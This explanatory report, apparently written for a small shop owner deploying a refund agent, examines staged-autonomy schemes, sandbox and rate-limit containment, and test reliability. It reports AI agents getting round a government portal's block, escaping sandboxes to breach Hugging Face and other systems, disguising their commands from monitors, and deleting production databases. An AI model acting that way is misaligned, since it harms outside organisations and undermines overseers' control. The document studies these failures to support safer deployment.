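| Autonomous | 0.97 | 100 | It goes ahead if it passes the safety policy |

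The agent starts as an Observer. In its first request, it reports that 15 workloads have waited eight minutes because all ten servers in a group are busy, and it proposes raising the cap to 20. An engineer checks the figures and marks the diagnosis correct. After two weeks, engineers have graded ten requests, marking seven correct, two partly correct and one wrong because the rush passed by itself within two minutes. A partly correct request counts as half, so the agent's accuracy is (7 + 0.5 × 2) / 10 = 0.80, and it becomes an Advisor. If nobody grades a request within seven days, it expires and doesn't count.

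As an Advisor, the agent can act only with approval. Over the next month it makes 25 requests, and engineers deny three. Its accuracy reaches 0.86 and it becomes Supervised, but its permissions stay the same. After six months, it has an accuracy of 0.93 and 55 executions, enough to become Trusted.

The agent still can't act alone, because the administrator has set a ceiling of Supervised on these configuration files. Changes to them affect both cost and capacity, so the ceiling never rises automatically, whatever the agent's record. After reviewing the six months of history, she raises the ceiling to Trusted but excludes one especially sensitive group of servers from automatic changes. The organisation thus judges the agent's record separately from how much risk it will accept. The shop could do the same by still requiring approval for refunds above $500, however many small ones the agent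 gets right.

In month eight, an update to the underlying model makes the agent worse. Its accuracy since the start is still 0.91, but its accuracy over the last 50 verdicts has fallen to 0.82. AIP uses the rolling 50-verdict figure, so requests go back to a person for approval.

In AIP's walkthrough, the agent drops from Trusted to Supervised, but under AIP's own rule it should drop to Advisor, the highest level whose conditions it meets. An agent keeps a level until its accuracy falls more than 0.02 below that level's minimum, a buffer that serves the same purpose as AWS's five points. The minimum for Supervised is 0.85, so an agent loses that level when its accuracy falls below 0.83, and this agent's accuracy is 0.82. The error makes no practical difference here, since both levels require approval for everything, but the same error one level higher would let an agent act alone when it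 shouldn't.

The policy file also omits the walkthrough's minimums for promotion, which are 10, 20 and 50 graded requests for successive levels. Without them, a new agent could become an Advisor after a single correct verdict, because its accuracy would be 1.0.

An agent also regains Trusted status quickly after a demotion. Its count of executions never falls, so only its recent accuracy has to recover. That may be suitable when the demotion came from a faulty update that engineers have since reversed. It is less suitable for a shop whose agent was demoted because a fraudster found a way to trick it, since a few weeks without incident don't show that the trick has stopped working.

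AIP's best idea may be to separate approval from grading. An on-call engineer decides whether a change should go ahead. Someone else can judge later whether the agent's diagnosis was right, and only that judgment affects the agent's level. The agent therefore can't be promoted just because tired engineers keep approving its changes.

### What other schemes require

Four other schemes set out what an agent must show before it gets more permissions. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) covers agents in the automated process that builds, tests and releases software. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) covers teams in which people delegate office or programming work to AI. *The Agentic Trust Framework* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) names its levels after jobs, from Intern to Principal. IDC's conditions apply to any business function and have no fixed levels.

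| Scheme | Evidence required for promotion | Demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Baqar and colleagues | 85% accuracy over 30 recommendations to act with approval; 90% agreement with approvers over 50 actions to act alone within narrow bounds; 95% success and no policy violations over 100 deployments for full autonomy with a kill switch | No rule stated |
| Bara | 3, 5 and 8 cycles of work at successive levels; error rate below the level's limit; no critical errors; enough people to check the work at the next level | Immediate after a critical error, two cycles above the error limit, or a shortage of people to check; any team member can trigger it |
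| Cloud Security Alliance | 2, 4 and 8 weeks at successive levels; accuracy above 95% for the third level and 99% for the fourth; no critical incidents; security checks, business value and sign-off | Automatic after any significant incident at the top level |
| IDC | Sustained accuracy; a statistically significant volume of real work; no critical corrections; a complete audit trail; explained outputs; a proposal limited to the activity demonstrated | People can take back control at any time; no automatic trigger |

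The Cloud Security Alliance lists automated customer refunds, within limits, as a third-level task. Under its timetable, the shop's agent would spend at least two weeks observing and four weeks recommending refunds before issuing any on its own. Bara describes HAIF's thresholds as reasoned estimates that still need calibration, and the other schemes don't derive their numbers from data either. Whether 30 or even 100 cases can support such percentages is a separate statistical question.

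In all four schemes, the agent must earn each increase in permissions, and a good average can't offset a critical failure, at least by the last step. Other schemes should include IDC's last condition, under which an agent that has handled routine invoices well may ask to handle those on its own, but not to run the whole accounts department. For the shop, a good record on refunds under $50 would support letting the agent issue those refunds on its own, but wouldn't by itself support a $900 limit.

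Most of the designs, including AWS's, also promote agents slowly and demote them quickly. Bara calls this "asymmetry by design" and intends it to counter the pressure on organisations to delegate too much. The asymmetry is justified because demoting an agent too late does more harm than promoting it too late. If the shop raises the agent's cap a month late, its staff spend that month on refunds the agent could have handled, whereas lowering the cap a month late gives a fraudster a month to exploit the weakness he has found.

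GitLab agrees that an agent should earn wider autonomy on evidence, and advises teams to write down the success rate and number of cases that would justify the next step. Once an agent meets that standard, GitLab would have teams explain at regular reviews why its autonomy hasn't widened. This guards against teams collecting good results and never acting on them. It also adds to the pressure that Bara wants to resist, so an owner who adopts the practice should require these explanations only for steps below a firm limit on autonomy.

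### When the record measures the reviewer

Several schemes measure an agent partly by how often people accept its proposals. The Cloud Security Alliance asks for an acceptance rate above 95% before an agent acts without approval. Anthropic's experiment showed that people often approve even dangerous requests. A bad agent could therefore meet the threshold in four weeks if its reviewers are careless.

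IDC calls a sustained fall in reviewers' corrections the strongest evidence that an activity is ready for automation. The fall could mean that the agent has improved, but corrections also fall when reviewers get tired.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) base promotion on how often people correct an agent's work. They divide the agent's outputs for one skill into separate windows and calculate the share that a person had to correct. An agent can move up only if that share is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. If a validated automatic scorer is available, enough outputs must also pass its checks. A named person must then authorise the promotion, but demotion is automatic if corrections rise too far or the agent meets unfamiliar inputs. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that an absence of corrections can mean an inattentive reviewer rather than a flawless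 agent, and they recommend seeded checks like those described earlier to tell the two apart.

The formula requires improvement, so an agent that needed no corrections three windows ago and needs none now doesn't qualify for promotion. An owner could fix this by dropping the improvement condition for agents already well below the limit.

### How fast is fast demotion?

"Immediate" demotion reduces permissions as soon as the measured score crosses a threshold, but the agent may have become less accurate well before that. Suppose the update in AIP's example cuts the agent's true accuracy from 93% to 82% overnight. A Trusted agent loses its level when its score over the 50-verdict window falls below 0.90, which takes about 14 verdicts on the new version on average. By then the agent has already made all 14 changes, because people grade a Trusted agent's changes only after it makes them.

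A demotion rule can also use the wrong trigger. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates a rule that combines an agent's trust, stability and risk into one readiness score. The agent moves up a level after three consecutive scores clearly above its current band. It moves down only if the score falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval. The paper compares this rule with a symmetric one that requires three consecutive readings to move an agent up or down. The comparison uses 100 simulated histories, each with a 20-interval period of degraded performance.

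When performance collapsed suddenly, the rule cut permissions in the same interval, on average two intervals sooner than the symmetric rule. When the same decline was gradual, the rule cut permissions in only 4 of the 100 histories, because each drop was usually too small to trigger a demotion, however far performance fell in total. The agent held more authority than its readiness justified for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 intervals, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule.

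The experiment is entirely synthetic, and the levels had no permissions attached, so the durations don't apply to a shop. But the flaw follows from the rule and would appear anywhere the rule is used. Fraud often spreads gradually, as one person finds a trick and tells others. AWS and AIP compare the agent with a fixed floor, which a slow decline eventually crosses, and the shop should do the same. It could also add a trigger for sudden drops, which are slow to show up in a 50-action average.

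### Results from working systems

Some measured evidence comes from T-Tech, a company that widened an agent's autonomy in stages. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which handles customer support chats and the forms and menus behind them.

T-Tech began by logging how human operators handled cases, typically for a week or one business cycle. It trained a model on those logs and used it as a copilot, which proposed each important action for an operator to accept or correct. T-Tech then used the operators' responses to train a second model, the critic, to estimate whether a proposed action was right. In the last stage, the system carries out actions that the critic rates highly enough and hands the rest to an operator. At first a person still confirmed the end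 of every session, but later the system could finish some alone. If quality measures worsen for one type of request, that type automatically returns to copilot mode until T-Tech has retrained and recalibrated the models.

In a week-long trial with about 15,500 customers in each group, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. Operators spent 139 seconds of active time per customer, 39% less than the 227 seconds in human-only work. When operators graded the results blind, there was no statistically significant difference in quality.

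A second trial comes closer to testing a single promotion, because it compared the system with and without mandatory human confirmation at the end. Removing the confirmation cut operators' time from 188 seconds to 150, again with no significant change in quality. The paper reports this as a 25% reduction, but its averages give 20%.

These results are good, but they come from one company and mostly routine procedures. Each is based on only a week of data, and a rare, expensive mistake might not show up in a week or in an average quality grade. The paper is also inconsistent about how much freedom the system has. It says the critic can approve messages to customers in the final stage, but its ethics statement says such messages need explicit human approval.

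Acceptance rates can also understate how well an agent performs, as in T-Tech's data. Operators accepted about 87% of proposed clicks but only 51% of proposed messages, and 37% of all rejections were due to personal preference or optional steps. A company that counted every rejection as an error would withhold wider permissions from an agent whose only fault was its tone.

The other reports from practice contain less evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance describes an unnamed healthcare IT team whose agent spent two weeks observing and four weeks making recommendations. People approved over 95% of the recommendations unchanged. GitLab describes an unnamed company where engineers distrusted the first AI code reviewer. A few teams later found a better one useful, and the company then widened its role. Neither report gives incident rates from before and after permissions were widened.

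Baqar and colleagues give before-and-after figures, but they describe them as "anonymized/simulated", and some differ between the text and the table. Before the agents were introduced, releasing a change took 4.8 hours according to the table and 5.2 according to the text. The agents moved up the autonomy levels on a fixed schedule and stopped one level short of full autonomy, so the last and strictest criterion was never used. People overrode the agents in 12.6% or 14.3% of cases, depending on which figure is right. The agents can't have met the scheme's requirement of 90% agreement unless most of the overrides came at the start.

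None of these organisations compared an agent whose permissions were widened in stages with the same agent given its final permissions from the first day. T-Tech's trials show that a staged rollout can produce a useful system, but not that the stages made the system safer. Nobody has yet published evidence that organisations using AWS's design, AIP, HAIF, the Agentic Trust Framework or IDC's conditions have fewer incidents than those that don't.

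A public trial in Utah may eventually provide some evidence from a setting where mistakes matter more. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes an agent from Doctronic that can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs. Healthesystems reports that physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the agent may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan, whatever its record.

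Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That rate would pass Baqar and colleagues' 90% threshold but fail the Cloud Security Alliance's 95%. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The state's medical licensing board asked for the programme to be suspended. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that Utah's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a physician reviews every recommendation. The results so far therefore don't cover the step that worries the board, which is sending renewals to patients before a physician has seen them.

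## Whether read-only access, sandboxes and rate limits contain harm

Staged promotion starts an agent with few permissions, on the assumption that it can do little harm while its record is short. Some people who judge agents by what they can access would go further and admit a tightly restricted agent whatever its test scores. Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 are relevant to whether this is safe. They matter to the shop's owner because she plans to rely on the same limits.

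### Reading can do the harm

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine in Australia through a statistics portal run by Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got round the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI said these included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

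The agent's task was only to look things up, and nobody has reported that it changed a record. But if the files had contained patients' claims, the agent would have done harm as soon as it opened them. Read-only credentials wouldn't have helped, because a credential limits an agent only in the system that issued it. On the open web, the agent can try systems whose owners never gave it permission.

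The portal was a dated system that didn't enforce its own refusals. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach from OpenAI on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, and is investigating why its own systems missed it. For the shop, "read-only" could describe an agent that sees one customer's orders or an agent with a web browser, and the label is reassuring only for the first, because its access is narrow.

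A read-only agent can also do harm by being wrong. If it tells a support worker that a customer has missed the return deadline when he has 20 days left, the worker might refuse the refund. The customer would then lose money even though the agent changed nothing in the database. In the Utah prescription trial, physicians disagreed with about 9% of the agent's recommendations to renew. If they had signed everything unread, some patients would have received medicine that a physician thought they shouldn't have.

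No permission setting limits the harm from an agent's wrong advice, because the person who acts on it can do what the agent isn't permitted to do. The size of the harm depends on that person's authority. A wrong answer to a shop's support worker might cost one customer $40, but the same mistake in a summary that the shop's owner uses to rewrite her returns policy could affect every customer. So a read-only agent still needs to meet an accuracy threshold if people act on its answers.

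### Sandboxes with an open door

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In six runs, the model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The worst incident exposed credentials and a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, harmful software the model had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

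The machines had live internet access all along because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up, so the models didn't have to break out of anything. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

The prompt also told the models that they had no internet access, which made things worse because they mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. The owner could make the same mistake if she told her agent that it was practising on invented orders but left the live payment key in its configuration.

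The newest of the three models stopped when it concluded that its target was real, while the oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, continued. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated incidents. Even the model that stopped had already broken into a company's application, so its decision to stop came too late to serve as containment.

OpenAI had a different configuration failure on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company's report. An agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned unrelated results, it looked for other routes, found a gap in the network filtering, and asked a public chatbot questions. The direct harm seems to have been slight. But OpenAI's safety case had depended on the agent being unable to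 reach the live internet and on monitoring detecting any attempt that succeeded.

Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring detected it after 15 minutes. The automatic shutdown then failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The formula for a capped agent's maximum loss counted only the hours until somebody noticed, so it should also include the time taken to stop the agent. If the refund agent can pay out $3,000 an hour and keeps running for two and a half hours after somebody notices, the maximum loss rises from $12,000 to $19,500. The owner should therefore rehearse stopping the agent and measure how long it takes.

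### A tested sandbox that failed

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, is harder to blame on a forgotten setting. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them in sandboxes without direct internet access, and *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox. But the agents could reach an internal server that supplied them with software packages and was connected to the internet. They escaped the sandbox by exploiting previously unknown flaws in that server.

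Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and many recognised that it was outside their assigned task. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read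 the material, so the details are less certain than the main findings.

In this case, one agent could use what another had discovered because all of them had access to the same server. Sandboxes are usually judged one at a time, which can miss this risk. An owner who runs 20 copies of an agent in 20 sandboxes should also check what the sandboxes share. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that cutting off direct internet access isn't enough when agents can exploit shared services that lead outside. It recommends several independent controls because any one of them may fail.

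The sandbox still had weaknesses in how it was set up and supervised. Many agents had used the same credential for the package server. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. After a security alert on 27 June, on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package server. They took it offline and tightened its settings, and testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, which seems fair.

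The July escape used flaws that nobody knew about when OpenAI rebuilt the server, so inspecting the settings wouldn't have found them. OpenAI might have limited the damage by detecting the escape sooner. It says its current monitoring, which did not run on these tests, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The records of an agent's actions may also be vulnerable to tampering. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors ultimately see. The shop should take its record of refunds from the payment system, where the agent can't edit it, rather than from the agent's report.

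### When one action is enough

A rate limit gives little protection if an agent's first action is disastrous, such as deleting production data. A coding agent made by Replit, which sells an online coding tool, did this in July 2025, and similar cases followed in 2026.

Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes an incident at PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that it assumed belonged only to that environment. The volume held the production database and its backups, and a single request to the hosting company deleted them all within nine seconds.

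A rate limit would not have stopped this deletion, since even a limit of one a year would have allowed it. Other controls could have prevented it. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* identifies a token with far broader permissions than its purpose required, no separation between test and production for this action, and no confirmation step. PocketOS had also written safety rules into its prompts and configuration, but nothing enforced them.

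TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. A rate limit of 100 deleted files an hour would have saved nearly all of them. A limit on the number of commands might not have, because one command can delete everything in a folder. Rate limits should therefore count whatever the owner could lose, such as dollars, customer records or files.

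A rate limit, whatever unit it counts, doesn't help with a single action like deleting a shop's only order database. The owner has to either withhold permission to delete it or make sure she can undo the deletion.

### What backups and staged deletion change

When a company with a good backup loses its database, it loses only the data recorded since the last surviving copy and the time it takes to restore. PocketOS's last usable copy was three months old. *Claude-Powered AI Coding Tool Wipes Entire Company Database In Nine Seconds* (Kamel, 2026) puts the outage at about 30 hours, during which the company reconstructed bookings from payment histories and emails. It never recovered some recent data. If PocketOS had made a nightly copy in an account that the agent's token couldn't open, it would have lost at most about a day of bookings.

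A backup offers little protection if an agent can delete it along with the original data. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, where Claude Code was using a tool that can create or destroy whole server set-ups. The agent deleted two and a half years of records, along with the snapshots that the site's operator, Alexey Grigorev, was relying on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped him restore the data within about a day. He has since added deletion protection, planned regular tests of restoring the database, and reserved destructive commands for himself.

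Grigorev's restore tests are worth copying, since an untested backup may be incomplete. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer could restore only part of the data from backups.

Under staged deletion, a delete request hides the data at once, but the system erases it only after a waiting period, such as seven days. Anyone who notices a mistaken deletion in that time can reverse it in minutes and lose nothing, whereas restoring a backup loses the most recent work. This works only if the agent lacks permission to shorten the wait or erase the hidden data early. The wait must also be longer than people usually take to notice a mistake. PocketOS would have noticed immediately, but a shop might not miss a deleted folder of last year's invoices until its accountant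 asked for it.

The same idea works for payments. If the payment system holds each refund for 24 hours before sending it, staff can cancel any bad ones they find in that time without losing money. Honest customers wait a day longer, but for small refunds that may be better than asking a tired worker to approve every one.

Backups and delays can't retrieve information an agent has already disclosed. Backups also preserve errors, so if an agent has been entering wrong addresses for a month, that month's backups will contain them. An action is contained if the owner can tolerate its worst result or undo it in time. Rate limits and access restrictions help meet that condition but don't guarantee it.

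### Whether these cases count against limits

People who favour limits can reply that most of these incidents happened where limits were missing or had gaps. PocketOS gave its agent a token that could delete production. DataTalks.Club had no protection against deletion. Anthropic's sandbox had an open path to the internet, and OpenAI's had a gap in its filter. OpenAI also reports that its GPT-5.6 Sol model took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Nobody had told the agents which uses of their access were allowed, which the institute considers a possible contributing cause. Only the Hugging Face incident clearly required agents to defeat a barrier that its builders had reason to trust.

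This reply is mostly right, but it weakens the original claim. Anthropic, Irregular and OpenAI know far more about isolation than an online shop does, and each learned of its mistake only after an agent had exploited it. OpenAI's September gap came to light less than a month after the company published a plan for stricter network isolation. An owner who skips testing the agent because she trusts the sandbox therefore has to test the sandbox, and retest it after every change to it. For example, she could run a program in the agent's place and check whether it can reach an outside address or read another customer's order.

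A second reply is that the setting was unusual, because OpenAI and Anthropic were deliberately testing hacking ability and had switched off safeguards that their customers would normally have. The Hugging Face attack mainly involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using the instructions and software of its ordinary products could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this kind of test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says that its normal safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Both companies are making claims about their own products, and OpenAI describes some of its experiments as preliminary, but even a tenfold reduction would matter.

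Some of the evidence comes from outside hacking tests. The Medicare agent was looking up health statistics, and the September agent was searching for a blogger. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were using commercial products for ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's evaluations before deployment had missed these failures, and the company paused access to the model.

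Many of these agents started to go wrong when something blocked their work. The portal refused a request, the search tool returned nonsense, or a credential didn't work. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. A business agent will meet obstacles too, so the shop should find out what its refund agent does when an order number is missing or the payment system is down. It should also give the agent an easy way to stop and hand the case to a person.

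The agents that escaped could run code and open network connections. If the refund agent can only look up one customer's orders, send that customer a reply and submit a payment request, it has few means of attacking anything when it meets such an obstacle, even if its underlying model is very capable. This protection comes from the short list of tools, so adding a command line would make it a general-purpose agent even if its only assigned job were still refunds.

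An owner can verify a $50 cap in the payment system without knowing how the agent behaves, because the agent can't affect the cap by being clever. This is less true of a sandbox around an agent that runs code, because the sandbox's strength depends on how good the agent is at finding flaws in it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. A vendor's model update could therefore weaken the shop's sandbox without anyone changing its settings.

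### What each class can claim

The table gives the claim that survives for each class, the condition it depends on, and the harm that remains.

| Class | What the limit can contain | Condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Changes to the systems that issued the credentials | Those systems enforce the restriction, and the agent has no general web access | Disclosure of whatever it can read; wrong advice |
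| Sandboxed, with invented data | Harm to customers | No live credentials and no route to live systems, including through shared services | Escape by a capable agent that can run code |
| Sandboxed, doing live work | Most damage to neighbouring systems | A few fixed calls to the outside, and a second, independent network block | Misuse of the permitted calls |
| Rate-limited | Total loss from many small actions | The cap counts what is at stake, and no permitted action is both severe and irreversible | Slow failures; a single disastrous action, if the condition fails |
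| Approval-gated | Actions that nobody has approved | The live system refuses any action without a recorded approval | Bad actions that a person approves |
| Bounded | Actions outside the scope | The owner can afford or undo the worst action inside it | Bad decisions within the scope |

An owner can safely use an untested agent in only one of these cases, practice on invented orders with no code execution and no way to reach anything real. In the others she needs some evidence about the agent, though often not much. If her refund agent has few tools, sees one customer's orders at a time and can pay out no more than $2,000 a day, she can limit how much it pays to the wrong people. But the cap doesn't protect customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. The agent could refuse every honest claim for a month without approaching the cap, and she would find out only by measuring its accuracy.

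## Whether test results predict behaviour in production

Suppose the refund agent decides 90% of the shop's past cases correctly before release. The owner wants to infer that it will do about as well with next month's customers. Whether that inference is sound depends on how she runs and scores the test, how closely the test cases resemble live ones, and whether the agent behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

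### One success or eight in a row

An owner can't tell from a 90% average whether the agent would decide the same case correctly again. In *τ-bench*, a paper on simulated customer service, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k to measure this consistency. It is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. If every attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

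The better-known pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of some code, test them all and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit the shop, which can decide each refund only once.

To estimate pass^k, the owner runs each case at least k times, and preferably more. If the agent is right in c of n runs, the estimate for that case is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run was right:

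pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If nine of ten runs are correct, pass^2 is 36/45, or 80%. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all her cases.

The 43% figure assumes that all cases are equally hard. An agent that always decides 90% of cases correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. If an erratic agent has a 10% chance of paying a bad claim each time, a fraudster who submits the claim eight times has a 57% chance of being paid at least once. Resubmitting a rejected claim gains him nothing against a consistent agent, but if he finds a bad claim that it approves, it will pay him every time. The consistent agent's weakness is easier to manage, because repeated tests can show which kinds of case it gets wrong, and the owner can send those to staff.

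The same arithmetic applies to repeated attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of planted instructions in an internal test, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 19% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 98% at the older rate. In another test, where attackers adapt to the model's answers, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts, which is the same idea as pass^k.

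### How consistent current agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes, cancels and refunds bookings for simulated customers. GAIA consists of general research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. The researchers ran each task five times and calculated twelve measures under four headings.

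| Heading | How they measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Compared the outcomes, actions and costs of repeated runs | Modest at best; agents often fail tasks they have already solved |
| Robustness | Divided accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy | Most models cope with tool faults and renamed data fields; rewording the request still affects many |
| Predictability | Compared the agent's stated confidence with its results | Confidence matches average accuracy better than before, but doesn't reliably separate successes from failures |
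| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate their severity | The newest models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Overall reliability, which averages the first three headings, rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of attempting a task.

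The formula for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The result is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half the runs succeed, so an agent that always fails also scores 1. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the lowest-ranked agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80. The top-ranked agent has an accuracy of 74.6%, but its consistency is only slightly higher, at 0.83. A consistency threshold is therefore useful only alongside an accuracy threshold.

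Reliability on one kind of work is weak evidence of reliability on another. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports 79.5% accuracy and an overall consistency of 0.84, while Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 reports 62.8% and 0.61 on GAIA. On the airline tasks, the model's outcome consistency was 0.83. If its chance of success had been 79.5% on every task, its outcome consistency over five runs would have been about 0.48, so the model must mostly have succeeded or failed at the same tasks each time.

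GPT-5.5 also broke at least one rule in about 6% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.60 on a scale where medium is 0.5 and high is 1. Its safety score was still 0.96, because the score is 1 minus the product of frequency and severity. The agent would pass a threshold of 0.95, but a company that allowed no wrong refunds might well reject it. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall average and treat any drop in it as a violation of a hard constraint.

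They suggest that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores before moving an agent from a pilot to production, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review. This is sensible, but their experiments can't show that agents with higher scores fail less in live work. They come closest by matching known incidents with measures that might have given a warning. For example, they argue that testing Replit's agent with reworded instructions would have revealed whether it still obeyed a ban on deleting the database, but it's much easier to pick the right test after an incident than before one.

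### Errors in the test itself

Twenty-four of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench contained errors such as wrong reference answers or ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Accuracy was higher on those 26 than on the full set. The agents' confidence also matched their results better, since a confident, correct agent looks overconfident when the reference answer is wrong.

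The shop's past refund decisions also contain staff mistakes, so someone should recheck a random sample before the owner grades the agent against them. Rechecking only the cases where the agent and the staff disagree would overstate the agent's accuracy, because mistakes they both made would still count as correct.

A score is also misleading if the agent can look up the answers. When the Princeton group audited its GAIA set-up, it found that the agent had access to a directory containing the answers. In many cases, the agent had instead gone to a website that hosted them. The group blocked access to both. A past order in the shop's database may likewise carry the note "refunded in full, 3 March", and an agent that reads the note will do well on old cases even if it cannot judge new ones.

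Scores also become less useful once developers have tuned an agent to the test cases. In one set of attack tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had not used to generate training data. The owner could similarly withhold a hundred refund cases from whoever writes the agent's instructions until the instructions are final.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the decision to deploy an agent can depend on the sample of tasks, their mix of difficulty, the judge and the choice of held-back cases. An agent that looks better overall may be better only at the kinds of task in the sample.

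The mix of routine and difficult cases is the easiest of these to correct for. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from production conversations that its existing models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. Suppose half the shop's test cases are routine and half are disputed, and the agent decides 98% of the routine ones and 70% of the disputed ones correctly. Its test score is 84%, but if only 5% of live claims are disputed, the owner should expect it to get 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6% right. To make this correction, she has to know the live mix, which fraudsters can change.

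Small differences between the test copy and the live system also affect results. In the simulated computer-parts shop that Ritchie and colleagues used, three models searched for graphics cards by "Vortex Labs", but the database stored the brand as one word. Their searches returned nothing, so they reported that the shop didn't carry those cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed the empty result was odd and tried other searches. A test database with tidier names would have hidden this difference between the models.

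### The success bar and the scoring rule

METR measures how long a software task an agent can complete, where a task's length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and an agent may finish a four-hour task much faster than a person would.

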